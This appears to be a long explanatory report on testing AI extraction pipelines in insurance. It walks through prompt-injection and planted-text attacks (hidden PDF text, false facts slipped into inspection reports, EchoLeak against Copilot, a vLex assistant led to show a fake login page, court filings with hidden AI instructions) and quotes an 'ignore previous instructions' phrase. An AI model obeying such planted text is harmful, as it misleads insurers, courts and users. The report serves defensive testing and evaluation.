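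In Gemini 3's web chat, none of the 25 examples worked in documents of up to 80 pages, but 21 worked when the document had 120. Liu and Ming think the service read shorter documents as page images and switched to extracted text for the longest one, without telling the user. A PDF holding an application, a survey and ten years of loss records could easily pass 120 pages, so an insurer that tested only short files could wrongly conclude that the service was safe.

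Many mismatches are innocent. Scanning software often adds an invisible layer of recognised text so that people can search the scan. Liu and Ming also checked 4,722 academic papers and found that 6.81% had fonts that force software to guess at characters. The 30 cases they examined by hand were all harmless by-products of the software that made the files. An insurer that treated every mismatch as attempted fraud would accuse many honest customers.

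### Who could plant text, and what they would gain

| Writer | Documents they supply or handle | What they could gain | Fields they might target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Application form, own survey, inspection report they forward | A lower premium, or cover the insurer would have refused | Sprinklers, roof year, prior losses |
| Broker | Cover note, retyped loss run, combined submission | Commission on business that would otherwise fall through | Number and size of losses |
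| Repair contractor | Estimates, invoices, emails to the adjuster | A larger or faster payment | Extent of damage, cause, repair cost |
| Claimant | Claim narrative, receipts, photographs | A larger payment, or less scrutiny | Date, cause, severity |
| Clinic | Treatment notes, medical bills | Payment for more treatment, or for costlier treatment | Diagnosis, treatment status |
| Opposing lawyer | Demand letters, court filings, expert reports | A higher settlement | Liability, injury severity |

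Anyone who forwards a PDF can alter it first, so the bakery's owner could have planted text in an inspection report that someone else wrote. The person who submits a document may also not know about hidden text in it, because a consultant or whoever wrote the template may have put it there. An insurer that finds planted text therefore has to establish where it came from before accusing anyone.

A broker can learn more easily than an applicant which changes to a document influence the model. A bakery owner sends one submission and gets one price, but a broker sends many and can compare the offers. The broker also has more to lose, because an insurer that caught one altered loss run would probably recheck every file from the same office.

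A document stored internally can still be untrustworthy. *Use Case Catalog* (2026), an unofficial draft describing hypothetical insurance systems, notes that a litigated claim file is stored in the insurer's own repository but includes documents from opposing lawyers, claimants, doctors and experts. It also describes a system that searches the web for information about a company before the insurer offers cover. That company could plant favourable text on its own website without submitting anything.

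### From one document to next year's renewal

Suppose the pipeline accepts the hidden sentence about the annex. The bakery's application form lists sprinklers throughout, and the inspector now appears to confirm this. The two documents no longer show the conflict that might have sent the file to an underwriter. A model then summarizes the file, stating that sprinklers protect both buildings, and the underwriter who reads the summary has no reason to object.

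A year later, the pipeline may read that summary together with the renewal documents. Staff will probably trust the summary more than anything the applicant sends, because it came from the insurer's own system. It also contains no hidden text, so a check for hidden text at renewal won't flag it. If nobody opens the original PDF for five years, the insurer will have given $30,000 in discounts because of one sentence.

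An instruction in one document can also affect later processing steps and the reading of other documents. If a pipeline stores the source passage for each value, it may copy the instruction into the database, where a second model may later read it. If the pipeline puts a whole claim file into one prompt, an instruction in the contractor's invoice can affect how the model reports the adjuster's notes. Reading each document separately limits the instruction's effect to its own document, at least until a model combines the results.

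*Use Case Catalog* traces the effect of planted text through a five-step claim intake system, in which a model extracts the facts, classifies the claim, rates its severity, checks the cover and writes a summary that recommends a team to handle it. The model reads the customer's own words only in the first step. If planted text corrupts a field there, the other four steps use the wrong value, and the person who reviews the claim sees a summary based on it. A claimant who lowered the severity rating this way might face less scrutiny.

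Planted text can also take effect later, as an example from outside insurance shows. Infostart's *Rejtett parancsokkal is vezérelhető a mesterséges intelligencia, és súlyosak a következmények* (2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An attacker's email could sit in a company mailbox until an employee asked Copilot a question. Copilot might then read the email as a relevant source and leak information, without the employee clicking on anything. Claims departments use shared mailboxes full of messages from outsiders, so an assistant with access to them would have similar exposure.

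### How often people have tried it: 196,682 resumes

The best evidence on how often people plant text comes from job applications. Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 resumes from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, some from a candidate-matching product and the rest from employers' applicant-tracking systems. Their detector flagged 2,030 resumes, or about 1%, as containing hidden text meant to influence screening.

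The researchers call this figure a conservative lower bound, but the evidence for that is thin. From a sample checked by hand, they estimated that 86.1% of the flags were correct. If that held for the whole collection, about 1,750 resumes, or 0.9%, contained real attempts. They also checked 100 unflagged resumes and found no hidden text, but that sample is too small to rule out a rate of 2% or 3% among the rest. The true figure could therefore be well above 1% or slightly below it.

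More than 90% of the flagged resumes contained hidden skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, but no instructions to the model. Of those that did contain instructions, about 60% combined several techniques. All the instructions were in ordinary readable language, and Zhang and colleagues found none of the strange-looking, computer-generated strings that researchers use to defeat a particular model.

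The study's detailed figures show a jump followed by a fall, although its abstract reports a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. In the applicant-tracking collection, which goes back to 2019, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the other collection, which starts in July 2024, the rate fell from about 1.5% to 1.0% by late 2025. The estimated number of such resumes in that second collection still grew because more people were applying.

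Applicants were therefore hiding text before employers commonly used language models to screen resumes, presumably to fool keyword searches. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the jump in 2024, and that fear of getting caught caused the later fall. Even executive-level candidates hid text at above-average rates. The study didn't examine hiring decisions, so it can't show whether the hidden text got anyone a job.

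Email attackers have also tried adding text that contains no instructions. The security company Sublime Security found phishing emails padded with hidden harmless text, in one case a whole romance novel, apparently to make an AI filter classify them as safe. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* reports that a researcher at the company had seen a few dozen cases in one week but had not seen the trick work.

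### Two court cases and a legal assistant

On 24 July 2026, Matthew Elliott, representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, filed a motion in a Connecticut court. It contained an instruction in tiny white text for any AI model reviewing the motion to agree with it. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the court became suspicious because the motion had more white space than Elliott's other filings. When Judge Walter Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself, Elliott hid more messages, including jokes, in his next filings. He told Koebler that the hidden text was an "audit" of the court's systems.

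The attempt could not have worked on the court, which does not use AI to review filings. Spader had denied the motion after reading a printed copy, as Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden "Prompt-Injection" Text In Filings* reports. He still sanctioned Elliott on 6 August, because he considered the attempt itself an abuse. Elliott may no longer file electronically and must bring paper copies to the clerk's office.

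404 Media, the outlet that published Koebler's article, gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked it to rule. ChatGPT ruled against Elliott and, when asked about hidden instructions, said it had noticed and ignored them. The result is encouraging, but 404 Media tested only one product with a crude order, and the motion may have been weak enough to lose anyway. ChatGPT mentioned the hidden text only when asked, so its reply is poor evidence of what affected the ruling. An insurer's pipeline would probably never include that question. The test also doesn't show how ChatGPT would treat a planted fact, because the hidden text was an order.

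An informal classroom trap had the opposite result. Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University, gave an online assignment containing a hidden instruction to include an irrelevant mention of Madagascar. According to Infostart, 32 of his 35 students submitted answers that included it. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and the models the students used are unknown. But it shows that ordinary products were still following hidden instructions, at least when the request was harmless and easy to fit into the answer.

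In May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, caught two lawyers who had hidden instructions in a petition. The instructions, written in white text, told an AI system to contest the petition only superficially and leave the supporting documents unchallenged. Brazilian labour courts use AI on filings, and their system, Galileu, detected the hidden text before it reached the model. The lawyers had to pay about $16,000, a tenth of the sum at stake, and the court referred them to the bar, according to an article by the law firm Jones Walker on Mondaq.

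The same article describes a more serious flaw in Vincent, an AI assistant from the legal research company vLex. In December 2025, researchers at the security company PromptArmor hid text in a document and disguised it as a quotation from a witness. When a user asked Vincent for the document's direct quotations, it reproduced the hidden text, which included a web address. Vincent then displayed a fake vLex login screen from that address, and anything the user typed there would have gone to the attacker. vLex fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

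Extraction pipelines often make a similar request for the source passage behind each value. If an insurer's claims screen displays those passages as web content instead of plain text, a planted passage could do more than support a false value.

### What carries over to insurance

Jones Walker's article on Mondaq attributes the different outcomes to whether anything inspects a document before the model reads it and to what the system can do with the model's output. Both factors apply to insurers. A wrong sprinkler field affects one premium. *Use Case Catalog* describes a claims agent that can set reserves and issue payments. A manipulated repair estimate could lead such an agent to overpay without an adjuster seeing the claim.

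The preference for planted facts over orders probably also carries over from resume screening to insurance extraction, since both turn documents into fields. Connecticut requires people to verify what AI tools produce, but Spader noted that such a rule doesn't cover someone who manipulates the tool's input. Similarly, an insurer that checks each value against the extracted text won't catch false facts planted in that text.

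The 1% rate for resumes does not carry over to commercial property insurance. A job applicant writes the whole resume, can send it to hundreds of employers and risks little more than rejection. A commercial property applicant deals with a few insurers and can lose their cover or be prosecuted for fraud if they deliberately make a false statement. The insurer may also go back to the original documents after a large fire, when the owner has most to lose. But a resume only helps someone get an interview, while a false field in an insurance file can be worth thousands of dollars immediately. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

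Paper also offers only partial protection, because printing and scanning a document removes invisible text but may preserve faint text. According to The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*, Elliott pointed out that nothing would stop someone from putting pale grey text in a paper filing that the court then scanned.

A limited search in October 2026 found no confirmed case of prompt injection against an insurer. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Courts publish their decisions, but an insurer that catches planted text can decline the application or dispute the claim without telling anyone, and an insurer that misses the text can't report it.

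## Why a fixed set of test files misses these failures

People usually test an extraction pipeline on documents whose correct answers someone has already worked out. A fixed test set is a collection of such documents that stays the same from one test to the next. The bakery's file, with its six correct answers, could be one item in the set. A pipeline can get every item right and still invent panel years in live files or accept a hidden sentence about the annex.

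### What a fixed set does well

Because the documents and the key stay the same, a change in the score must come from the pipeline or from chance. Suppose a developer shortens the prompt and accidentally deletes the definition of "unknown". On the next test, the bakery's annex field changes from "unknown" to "yes", and the developer can restore the definition before the mistake affects anyone's premium. Developers call this regression testing, and a fixed set suits it well. An insurer that tested only on fresh documents every month couldn't easily tell whether a lower score meant a worse pipeline or harder documents.

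A fixed set is also cheap to use. An expert has to read each file once to write the answer key, but after that a test costs little more than the model's fees. The insurer can compare two vendors on the same files. It can also add a file whenever staff find a new kind of error, so they are more likely to notice if that error returns. But a good score is not a reliable estimate of how often the pipeline will fail in use.

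### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose the pipeline reads 20 test files without a failure. If it fails on a share p of all files, the chance of 20 clean results is (1 − p)^20, which is 5% when p is 13.9%. The result therefore can't rule out a failure rate as high as 13.9%, or about one file in seven, at the usual 95% confidence level. For n files without a failure, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

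| Test files, none with a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures that rate would cause in 10,000 live files |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,391 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |

These limits assume that the test files are a random sample of the files the pipeline will read. If all 300 came from one inspection firm that uses a single template, testing on them would be closer to repeating one test 300 times, and would show little about how the pipeline handles other firms' reports. Metamorphic tests, which change a document in a controlled way and check the effect on the output, provide more information from a small collection, but they don't make it a random sample.

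An applicant who wants a discount can choose what to submit, so neither the 13.9% nor the 1% applies to them. If the bakery's owner finds a hidden sentence that works nearly every time, the failure rate on his submissions is close to 100%, even if the pipeline reads every honest applicant's file correctly. The same sentence may also work for other applicants who copy it.

### One run of each file is too few

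A model's answers can change from run to run, so a single correct answer may be luck. In its *GenAI in Insurance Update* (2026), the life and health reinsurer RGA describes asking a model twice for a one-sentence summary of the underwriting concerns in the same synthetic medical document. One answer mentioned that the patient did not smoke. The other left that out and added abnormal blood fats, a sedentary lifestyle and a family history of disease. A model that compared the two answers rated their similarity at 7 out of 10.

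RGA then asked for a table of documented conditions with fixed columns, and the similarity rose to 9 or 10. Insurers can therefore reduce the variation by writing more precise prompts. But similarity measures only consistency, so a pipeline that reported a panel year of 2009 for the bakery every time would score 10.

A tester who runs a file once has a 95% chance of missing a fault that appears in 5% of runs. Running the file three times gives only a 14% chance of seeing the fault. The tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. If the fault appears in 1% of runs, the tester needs 299 runs for the same chance.

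Most fields don't need 59 runs per file, so a tester could save the repeated runs for the fields where a mistake costs the most, such as the annex sprinklers. Repeated runs also can't replace more files, because 300 runs on the bakery's report don't show how the pipeline reads another building's report.

### How an average hides invented values

Suppose a test set has 1,000 inspection reports, of which 700 give the age of the electrical panel and 300 don't. The model copies the age correctly from all 700. For the other 300, it answers "not stated" 270 times and invents an age 30 times. Its overall accuracy is 97%, but it invents an age in 10% of the reports that don't give one.

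Scoring all six of the bakery's fields together raises the average further. If the model makes no other errors, those 30 invented years are 30 mistakes in 6,000 answers, which is 99.5% accuracy. Including more fields in the average doesn't reduce what the errors cost. If the field were annex sprinklers and each invented "yes" gave away a $6,000 discount, the 30 errors would cost $180,000 a year.

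Accuracy also depends on how many of the test reports leave the field out. If 600 of every 1,000 live reports don't give the panel's age, the same model will make about 60 errors, and its accuracy will fall to 94%. If only 20 of the 1,000 test reports had left it out, the model would probably have made about two errors, for an accuracy of about 99.8%.

A test with no errors also establishes less when few of its reports omit the field in question. If only 90 of 300 reports omit the panel's age, the model has only 90 opportunities to invent it. The upper limit for that error is then 3.3%, even though 300 reports with no errors seem to support a failure rate below 1%. To show a rate below 1%, an insurer needs about 300 reports that omit the field, all answered correctly.

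### Test files that are easier than live ones

Test builders have good reasons to choose clean documents. Answer keys are easier to write for legible reports with no contradictions, and privacy rules may lead an insurer to use invented claims instead of real ones. But real files contain faded scans, handwritten corrections, missing pages and two versions of the same survey. They can also be much longer, and length was the deciding factor in Liu and Ming's test of Gemini 3's web chat.

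Many tests also start too late in the process. A test that uses plain text files skips file intake and text extraction, so it can't catch a hidden layer in a PDF or a table whose columns have shifted. The answer key has to come from the rendered page. Someone who wrote it from the extracted text of the bakery's loss run could copy the misplaced $12,000 as the amount paid on the oven fire, and the test would then count that wrong answer as correct.

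Tests on plain text are still useful for locating a fault, provided the same file is also tested as a PDF. If the model reports the fire correctly from clean text but gets it wrong from the PDF, the problem is probably in text extraction.

### Attack phrases that developers already know

An insurer might add some prompt injections to its test set, such as a line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Developers also know these phrases and use published attacks to train models and the filters that screen documents. A good score may therefore mean only that the system recognises familiar wording, or even an incidental feature of the test files, such as the font the tester used for every attack. It would not show how the system handles the sentence claiming that the annex has sprinklers, which contains no suspicious phrase.

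An adaptive test is harder to pass because the attacker sees how the system responds and adjusts the next attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks of this kind got past published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (requests designed to make a model break its rules).

Most people who submit documents have less opportunity to adapt an attack than a researcher does. But the bakery's owner could practise on a commercial chatbot, and if the insurer's pipeline uses the same model, some of what he learns may carry over. An adaptive test probably overstates what a typical applicant could do, but a determined broker could do more than a fixed list of old attacks would show.

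### Results that go out of date

RGA points out that suppliers update their language models periodically, which makes it hard to compare a system's accuracy over time. The insurer also changes the system when it rewrites a prompt, adds a permitted value to a field or replaces its PDF software. A 97% score from March may not hold after any of these changes.

A fixed set is most useful when the insurer runs it again after each change, but the insurer also needs to know how much the score varies when nothing has changed. On 100 files, a fall from 97% to 96% is a difference of one file, which chance could cause. RGA recommends testing this variation regularly so that insurers can distinguish it from the effect of a new model. It also warns that an imprecise prompt makes the comparison much harder, because answers from the same model already differ so much.

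A fixed test set also becomes outdated as inspection firms redesign their forms and applicants learn new ways to plant text. Developers who keep adjusting a prompt until it passes the same 200 files may end up with one that works better on those files than on new ones. Testing on files the developers never see would reveal this, as long as nobody uses the results to adjust the prompt further.

### A study of 20 synthetic claims

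The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for property and casualty actuaries, announced a proof of concept for turning claim files into data that actuaries can use (*New CAS Research Explores LLM Applications in Claims Analysis*). The study, *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues, 2026), describes its design and limits in unusual detail, so it shows what a small fixed test can and can't establish.

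The prototype uses OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to read workers' compensation claims, which concern injuries at work. In the first stage, the model reads each document separately and extracts details such as the type of injury, the treatment and any sign of litigation. In the second stage, it combines these details into up to 36 variables for the whole claim, such as injury severity and predicted final cost. Lieberthal and colleagues tested 14 of the 36.

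When documents disagree, the prototype ranks them with a score:

score = document weight × confidence × recency × importance for the variable

The document weight reflects how authoritative that type of document is. The main paper gives settlement notes a weight of 1.0, letters from medical providers 0.95, an adjuster's initial notes 0.70 and phone transcripts 0.45. Confidence is the model's own estimate of how certain it is. The model then receives the ranking and can depart from it by giving a reason.

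The researchers set the weights according to their view of claims practice and did not learn them from data. They acknowledge that poor weights could lead the system to misclassify claims systematically. A worked example in the technical appendix, by Tran, Lieberthal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, shows how much depends on a single weight. The example concerns the final cost of a claim:

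| Document | Weight | Confidence | Recency | Importance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical provider's letter | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.689 |
| Settlement notes | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.665 |

The medical letter narrowly comes first. But elsewhere the same appendix gives settlement notes a weight of 0.9, which would raise their score to 0.855 and put them first. Changing one weight can change which document the system ranks first, so a test result applies only to the weights used in that test.

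### The prototype's measures against hallucination

Lieberthal and colleagues used four measures to limit hallucination. The model has to choose many of its answers from a fixed list, give a reason that cites evidence in the documents, and state its confidence in each answer. Software then checks that the numbers are consistent. For instance, it flags a mismatch if the model predicts a final cost of $118,000 but places the claim in the $50,000 to $100,000 category.

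These measures make some errors easier to find, but the researchers acknowledge that the measures can't fully prevent coherent but wrong answers. An invented cost of $118,000 would pass the consistency check if the model also chose the matching category.

The lists of permitted answers mostly omit "unknown", which the paper describes as an option when a file contains too little information. It appears for only three of the 36 variables in the paper's table, and for none of the 14 that the researchers tested. Injury severity, for example, can be minor, moderate, major or catastrophic. The appendix lets the system leave a variable empty, but a model given only four severities to choose from may be more likely to guess. The researchers also planned to measure success partly by the share of fields the system filled in, a measure that, taken alone, would score an invented value above a correct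 blank.

### Test documents that a model wrote

The 20 claims were synthetic. The researchers started with artificial patient records from Synthea, an open-source program, and had a language model turn them into clinical notes. The model also wrote a summary of each case and used it to produce the adjuster notes, phone transcripts and other documents. This kept claim numbers, dates and medical details consistent across the file, but it also removed many of the factual conflicts that the second stage would have to resolve in a real claim.

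According to the appendix, GPT-4o mini both wrote test documents and read them. Lieberthal and colleagues warn that text from language models tends to follow patterns that language models recognise well. Real medical records contain odd abbreviations, scanning errors and ambiguities that the synthetic ones may lack. The prototype also accepts only plain text files, so the test could not detect differences between a PDF page and the text extracted from it.

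The researchers advise insurers to validate the system on their own claims before using it. They also say it lacks the privacy controls and error handling needed for live use, and doesn't track how an injury's severity changes over the life of a claim. They plan to release the code and synthetic data, which would let others add harder files.

### What the two reviewers measured

Two pharmacists in fellowship training compared the system's answers with the documents. They scored each claim on ten qualities, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), for a total of 200 scores per reviewer. Their averages were 4.01 and 4.22. An average of 4 out of 5 doesn't mean that 80% of the extracted values were correct.

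An average above 4 can also hide some very poor results. The second reviewer's scores had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1.25. If that figure covers all 200 scores, at least 15 of them must have been 1 or 2, because whole-number scores with fewer 1s and 2s could not have that average and spread.

The scoring form in Lieberthal's (2026) presentation slides, *LLMs for unstructured claims data*, included an item on whether the output was free of fabricated information. The published results don't include a separate score for that item or a count of invented values. Even if the reviewers had found no hallucinations in the 20 claims, the true share of claims with a hallucination could have been as high as 13.9%.

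The reviewers gave the same score only 51.5% of the time, and 38 of the 200 pairs of scores (19%) were at least two points apart. Their weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement. Lieberthal reports a kappa of only 0.34 for understanding and reasoning. A third reviewer settled the larger disagreements.

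About 60% of the disagreements were over borderline cases, such as whether an injury was moderate or major. A fixed answer key makes such judgements look settled. The problem is much smaller for the bakery's panel year, because two careful readers should agree that the report doesn't give it. A tester can therefore measure invented values more precisely than this study could measure severity.

Lieberthal and colleagues report more than 95% agreement with the experts when the system's confidence was above 0.85, and about 85% when it was between 0.70 and 0.85. Lower scores flagged cases for a person to check. By contrast, the models that Muhamed and colleagues tested were overconfident. But Lieberthal and colleagues don't report how many answers fell into each range, and a model is less likely to be confidently wrong on clean synthetic documents. An insurer would have to check the thresholds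 on its own files before accepting high-confidence answers without review.

The study also doesn't measure how much the answers vary between runs. Tran and colleagues say the system's temperature setting, which controls randomness, reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it, and they list measuring it as a future improvement. They say processing a claim with GPT-4o mini costs $0.10 to $0.20. At that price, running all 20 claims 59 times would cost $118 to $236. Software could compare the answers, so the pharmacists wouldn't have to read all 1,180 results.

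### The 420-claim reserving demonstration

Lieberthal and colleagues also tested whether the extracted severity categories could improve estimates of final claim costs. They used 420 synthetic claims with a known total final cost of $28,128,598. Their method, the chain ladder, projects future costs from how past claims developed. They applied it first to all the claims together and then separately to minor, moderate and major claims.

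| Method | Estimated final cost | Estimated IBNR | Error in IBNR | Error in final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims together | $28,180,995 | $857,325 | 6.5% | 0.19% |
| Separated by severity | $28,160,733 | $837,063 | 4.0% | 0.11% |
| True value | $28,128,598 | $804,928 | | |

IBNR, or "incurred but not reported", usually means the money an insurer needs for losses that have happened but that nobody has reported yet. In this demonstration, it means the final cost minus the amount already paid. The error in the IBNR fell from 6.5% to 4.0%, while the error in the final cost was below 0.2% with either method. The paper's summary could give the impression that 6.5% and 4.0% are errors in the final cost.

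The two estimates differ by $20,262, which the researchers say is not statistically significant. The demonstration shows that an actuary can feed the extracted categories into a standard method. It provides little evidence about whether the categories are right, because errors can cancel out in a total. If the system rated one major injury as moderate and one moderate injury as major, the reserve might barely change, but the insurer could mishandle both claims.

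### No test of planted text

Lieberthal and colleagues did not test prompt injection. They mention "adversarial scenarios" only as a subject for future research. The appendix's security section covers passwords for the model service, encryption, access controls and privacy, but not text that someone plants in a document.

Testers could try attacks based on the prototype's design. The model is supposed to give explicit statements a confidence of at least 0.9, so an explicit but false statement could rank highly. The system also takes the latest date it finds in a document as the document's date, and it treats future dates as current. A two-year-old claimant statement that mentions an appointment next month could therefore count as new.

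File names may be a weak point too. The prototype identifies a document's type mainly from keywords in its file name, then uses that type to set its weight. A mislabelled file could therefore have undue influence, though the researchers didn't test this. In the appendix's settings for injury severity, a claimant's statement has a document weight of 0.6 and an importance of 0.4, while a medical provider's letter has 1.0 for both. With the same confidence and recency, a claimant's statement misnamed as a provider's letter would score more than four times as high as it should. The insurer's staff would often name the files, which limits what a claimant could do on purpose, but a filing mistake would have the same effect.

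## Testing whether extracted values are supported by the document

To count how often a pipeline invents values, a tester needs to know what each test document supports for each field. This requires written definitions and human labels, which should be ready before anyone looks at the model's answers, because a plausible answer can influence the people checking it.

### Defining each field

A good definition covers what counts as an answer, which part of the property it concerns, and when the pipeline should abstain. For four of the bakery's fields, the definitions might be:

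| Field | What counts as an answer | When to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Annex sprinklers | "Yes" or "no" only if someone who inspected the annex recorded it | "Unknown" if nobody inspected the annex, or if inspectors disagree |
| Roof year | The year of the last full replacement | "Not stated" if the report gives only a repair date or an approximate age |
| Electrical panel year | The year of installation, from the report or a photographed label | "Not stated" if neither gives a year |
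| Prior water losses | The number of separate events, however many entries describe them | "Unclear" if two entries may or may not describe the same event |

A loose definition can put errors into the answer key. In prompt_risk's *UC1-P1 Extraction*, a demonstration of software for testing insurance prompts, the "police_report" field is for a report number if the customer mentions one. The key lists the fire department's report number as the correct answer for a kitchen fire, and the shop's own incident number for a customer's fall in a supermarket, so a model could pass this test while recording police reports that don't exist. In a third case, the model answered "none" although the text gave a warehouse's incident number, and the key doesn't score the field there.

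The key also leaves out fields whose wording can reasonably vary, so some errors go undetected. In the supermarket case, the model listed a witness among the parties, although the text mentions only a store manager who called an ambulance. The case still passed because the key does not cover that field.

### Choosing and labelling the files

The test files should be a random sample of the files the insurer receives, including those that failed at intake. A simple random sample may contain very few handwritten reports or 15-year-old surveys. The tester can avoid this by grouping files by document type, age, scan quality and line of business (the kind of cover, such as property or motor), then sampling at random from each group.

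The system that scores best can differ between these groups. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 extraction systems on 370 business documents tagged by length, scan quality and other features. A system's score falls when it leaves out values or adds wrong ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those over 50 pages. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 93.4% on scans and 81.0% on rotated or image-only pages, while Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, scored 74.2% on scans and 91.2% on rotated or image-only pages. The researchers' own company makes the product that ranked first, so that ranking needs independent confirmation, but the differences between document groups are still useful.

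Two people then independently label each file from the rendered page, recording the correct answer for each field and the passage that supports it. When they disagree, they check whether the field's definition allows both readings. If it does, they tighten the definition and label the field again. If only one reading is defensible, a third person can decide. *ExtractBench* used a similar rule when extraction systems disagreed about a value in a real document.

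When all the systems agreed, the team accepted their shared answer as a candidate for the key. An insurer should be careful with that shortcut, because several models could all put 2009 in the bakery's panel field, and the key would then list that error as the correct answer.

Values already in the insurer's database are also a poor answer key. Mo and colleagues compared their model's output with the corrective actions staff had recorded, which measures agreement with what staff did in the past. If a clerk had typed 2004 for the bakery's roof, a model that correctly read 2009 would be marked wrong.

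### Scoring each kind of error separately

| Error | When it applies | Bakery example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value | The documents support no answer, but the pipeline gives one | Panel year: 2009 |
| Wrong value | The documents support one answer, but the pipeline gives another | Roof year: 2004 |
| Omission | The output leaves out a fact without flagging a gap | The oven fire is missing from the list of losses |
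| Needless abstention | The documents support an answer, but the pipeline says "not stated" or "unclear" | Roof year: not stated |

The rate of invented values is the number of invented values divided by the number of fields where the model should have abstained. The denominator for the other three rates is the number of fields that had an answer. Omissions and needless abstentions should be counted separately because someone who sees "unclear" has a reason to open the report, but nothing alerts them to a fire the model left out.

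Two unrelated benchmarks are named *ExtractBench*. The one by Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) distinguishes a field that the model explicitly left empty from one missing from its output. The other treats the two alike, so a system that skips a blank field gets the same credit as one that correctly reports it as blank.

Ferguson and colleagues also attach a scoring rule to each field. An identifier has to match exactly, an amount may differ by a small margin, and a name only has to mean the same thing, so "ABC Corp" matches "ABC Corporation". A format check catches some failures. None of the six models they tested produced valid output for the company filings, which had the longest list of fields. But a format check can miss many other failures. On another type of document, 90% of the outputs were correctly formatted but only 12.5% passed on content.

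The tester can then weight each error by its cost. For annex sprinklers, the costs are again $6,000 for an invented "yes" and $150 for a needless "unknown". In this invented comparison, one version of the prompt makes far more errors but costs less:

| Prompt | Invented "yes" | Needless "unknown" | Total errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 6 | 20 | 26 | $39,000 |
| Version B | 2 | 90 | 92 | $25,500 |

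The weights should include costs to customers, because an error that raises the bakery's premium looks like a gain in the insurer's accounts.

### How many files to label

The usual formula for the number of labelled cases is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected error rate, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For an error rate near 2% and a margin of one percentage point, n = 3.8416 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.0001, or about 753.

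| Expected error rate | Margin, in percentage points | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 753 |
| 2% | 0.5 | 3,012 |
| 5% | 1 | 1,825 |
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 3,058 |

The formula is an approximation, and the Wilson interval is more accurate for low rates. If the tester found 15 errors in 753 cases, the Wilson interval would give a range of 1.2% to 3.3% for the true rate. Calculating how high the rate could be after a test with no failures is a separate problem and takes fewer files.

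Only reports that omit the panel's age can be used to measure how often the model invents a year for it. If 30% of reports omit it, the insurer needs about 2,510 reports to get 753 cases. Ten fields from one report don't count as ten independent cases, because one bad scan can cause errors in all of them.

Labelling this many files takes a lot of time. Ferguson and colleagues spent about 17 minutes filling 13 fields from each loan agreement, which averaged 137 pages, and about eight hours filling 369 fields from each company filing. If two people each spent ten minutes on every short inspection report, labelling 753 reports would take about 250 hours.

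Fields that are rare but expensive to get wrong need their own sample. If only 3% of submissions include a building that the inspector didn't enter, a random sample of 753 would contain about 23 such submissions. Even if the pipeline got all 23 right, its true failure rate on them could be as high as 12%. The tester could instead draw 300 of these submissions separately.

The tester shouldn't then pool the two samples to estimate the overall error rate. If the pipeline fails on 20% of the special files and 1% of the ordinary ones, pooling 300 special files with 453 ordinary ones gives an error rate of 8.6%. Weighting each group by its share of submissions gives 0.03 × 20% + 0.97 × 1%, or about 1.6%. The insurer needs both the 1.6% and the 20%, because the overall rate alone wouldn't show the problem with uninspected buildings.

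If only the overall rate matters, sampling each group in proportion to its size usually works better than taking equal samples. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a large set of exam questions by stated confidence, then estimated its overall accuracy from 200 labels. Equal samples from every group gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points. Proportional samples reduced the error to 2.46 points because most answers fell into a few large groups.

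### Changing the bakery's file on purpose

A metamorphic test can work even on an unlabelled file because the tester knows how each change should affect the output. The outcomes in this table are invented, and each test has ten runs.

| Change to the file | Expected result | Invented outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the sentence on the roof replacement | Roof year becomes "not stated" | "Not stated" in 7 runs, 2021 in 3 |
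| Change 2009 to 2019 | Roof year becomes 2019 | 2019 in all 10 |
| Reorder the pages | No field changes | No change in all 10 |
| Print and rescan the file | No field changes | Amount paid becomes $43,200 in all 10 |
| Add another note on the 2021 leak, with the same claim number | Prior water losses stay at 1 | 1 in 4 runs, 2 in 6 |
| Swap the descriptions of the two buildings | Main building becomes "unknown", annex becomes "yes" | Both "yes" in all 10 |

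When the tester deleted the sentence giving the roof's year, the model sometimes answered with the year of the leak. It had made no errors when the roof year was changed from 2009 to 2019, so it can read a roof year that is in the document but doesn't reliably abstain when there is none. If it had kept answering 2009 after the deletion, the tester should have checked for another copy of the date, perhaps in the application form or a hidden text layer, before attributing the error to the model.

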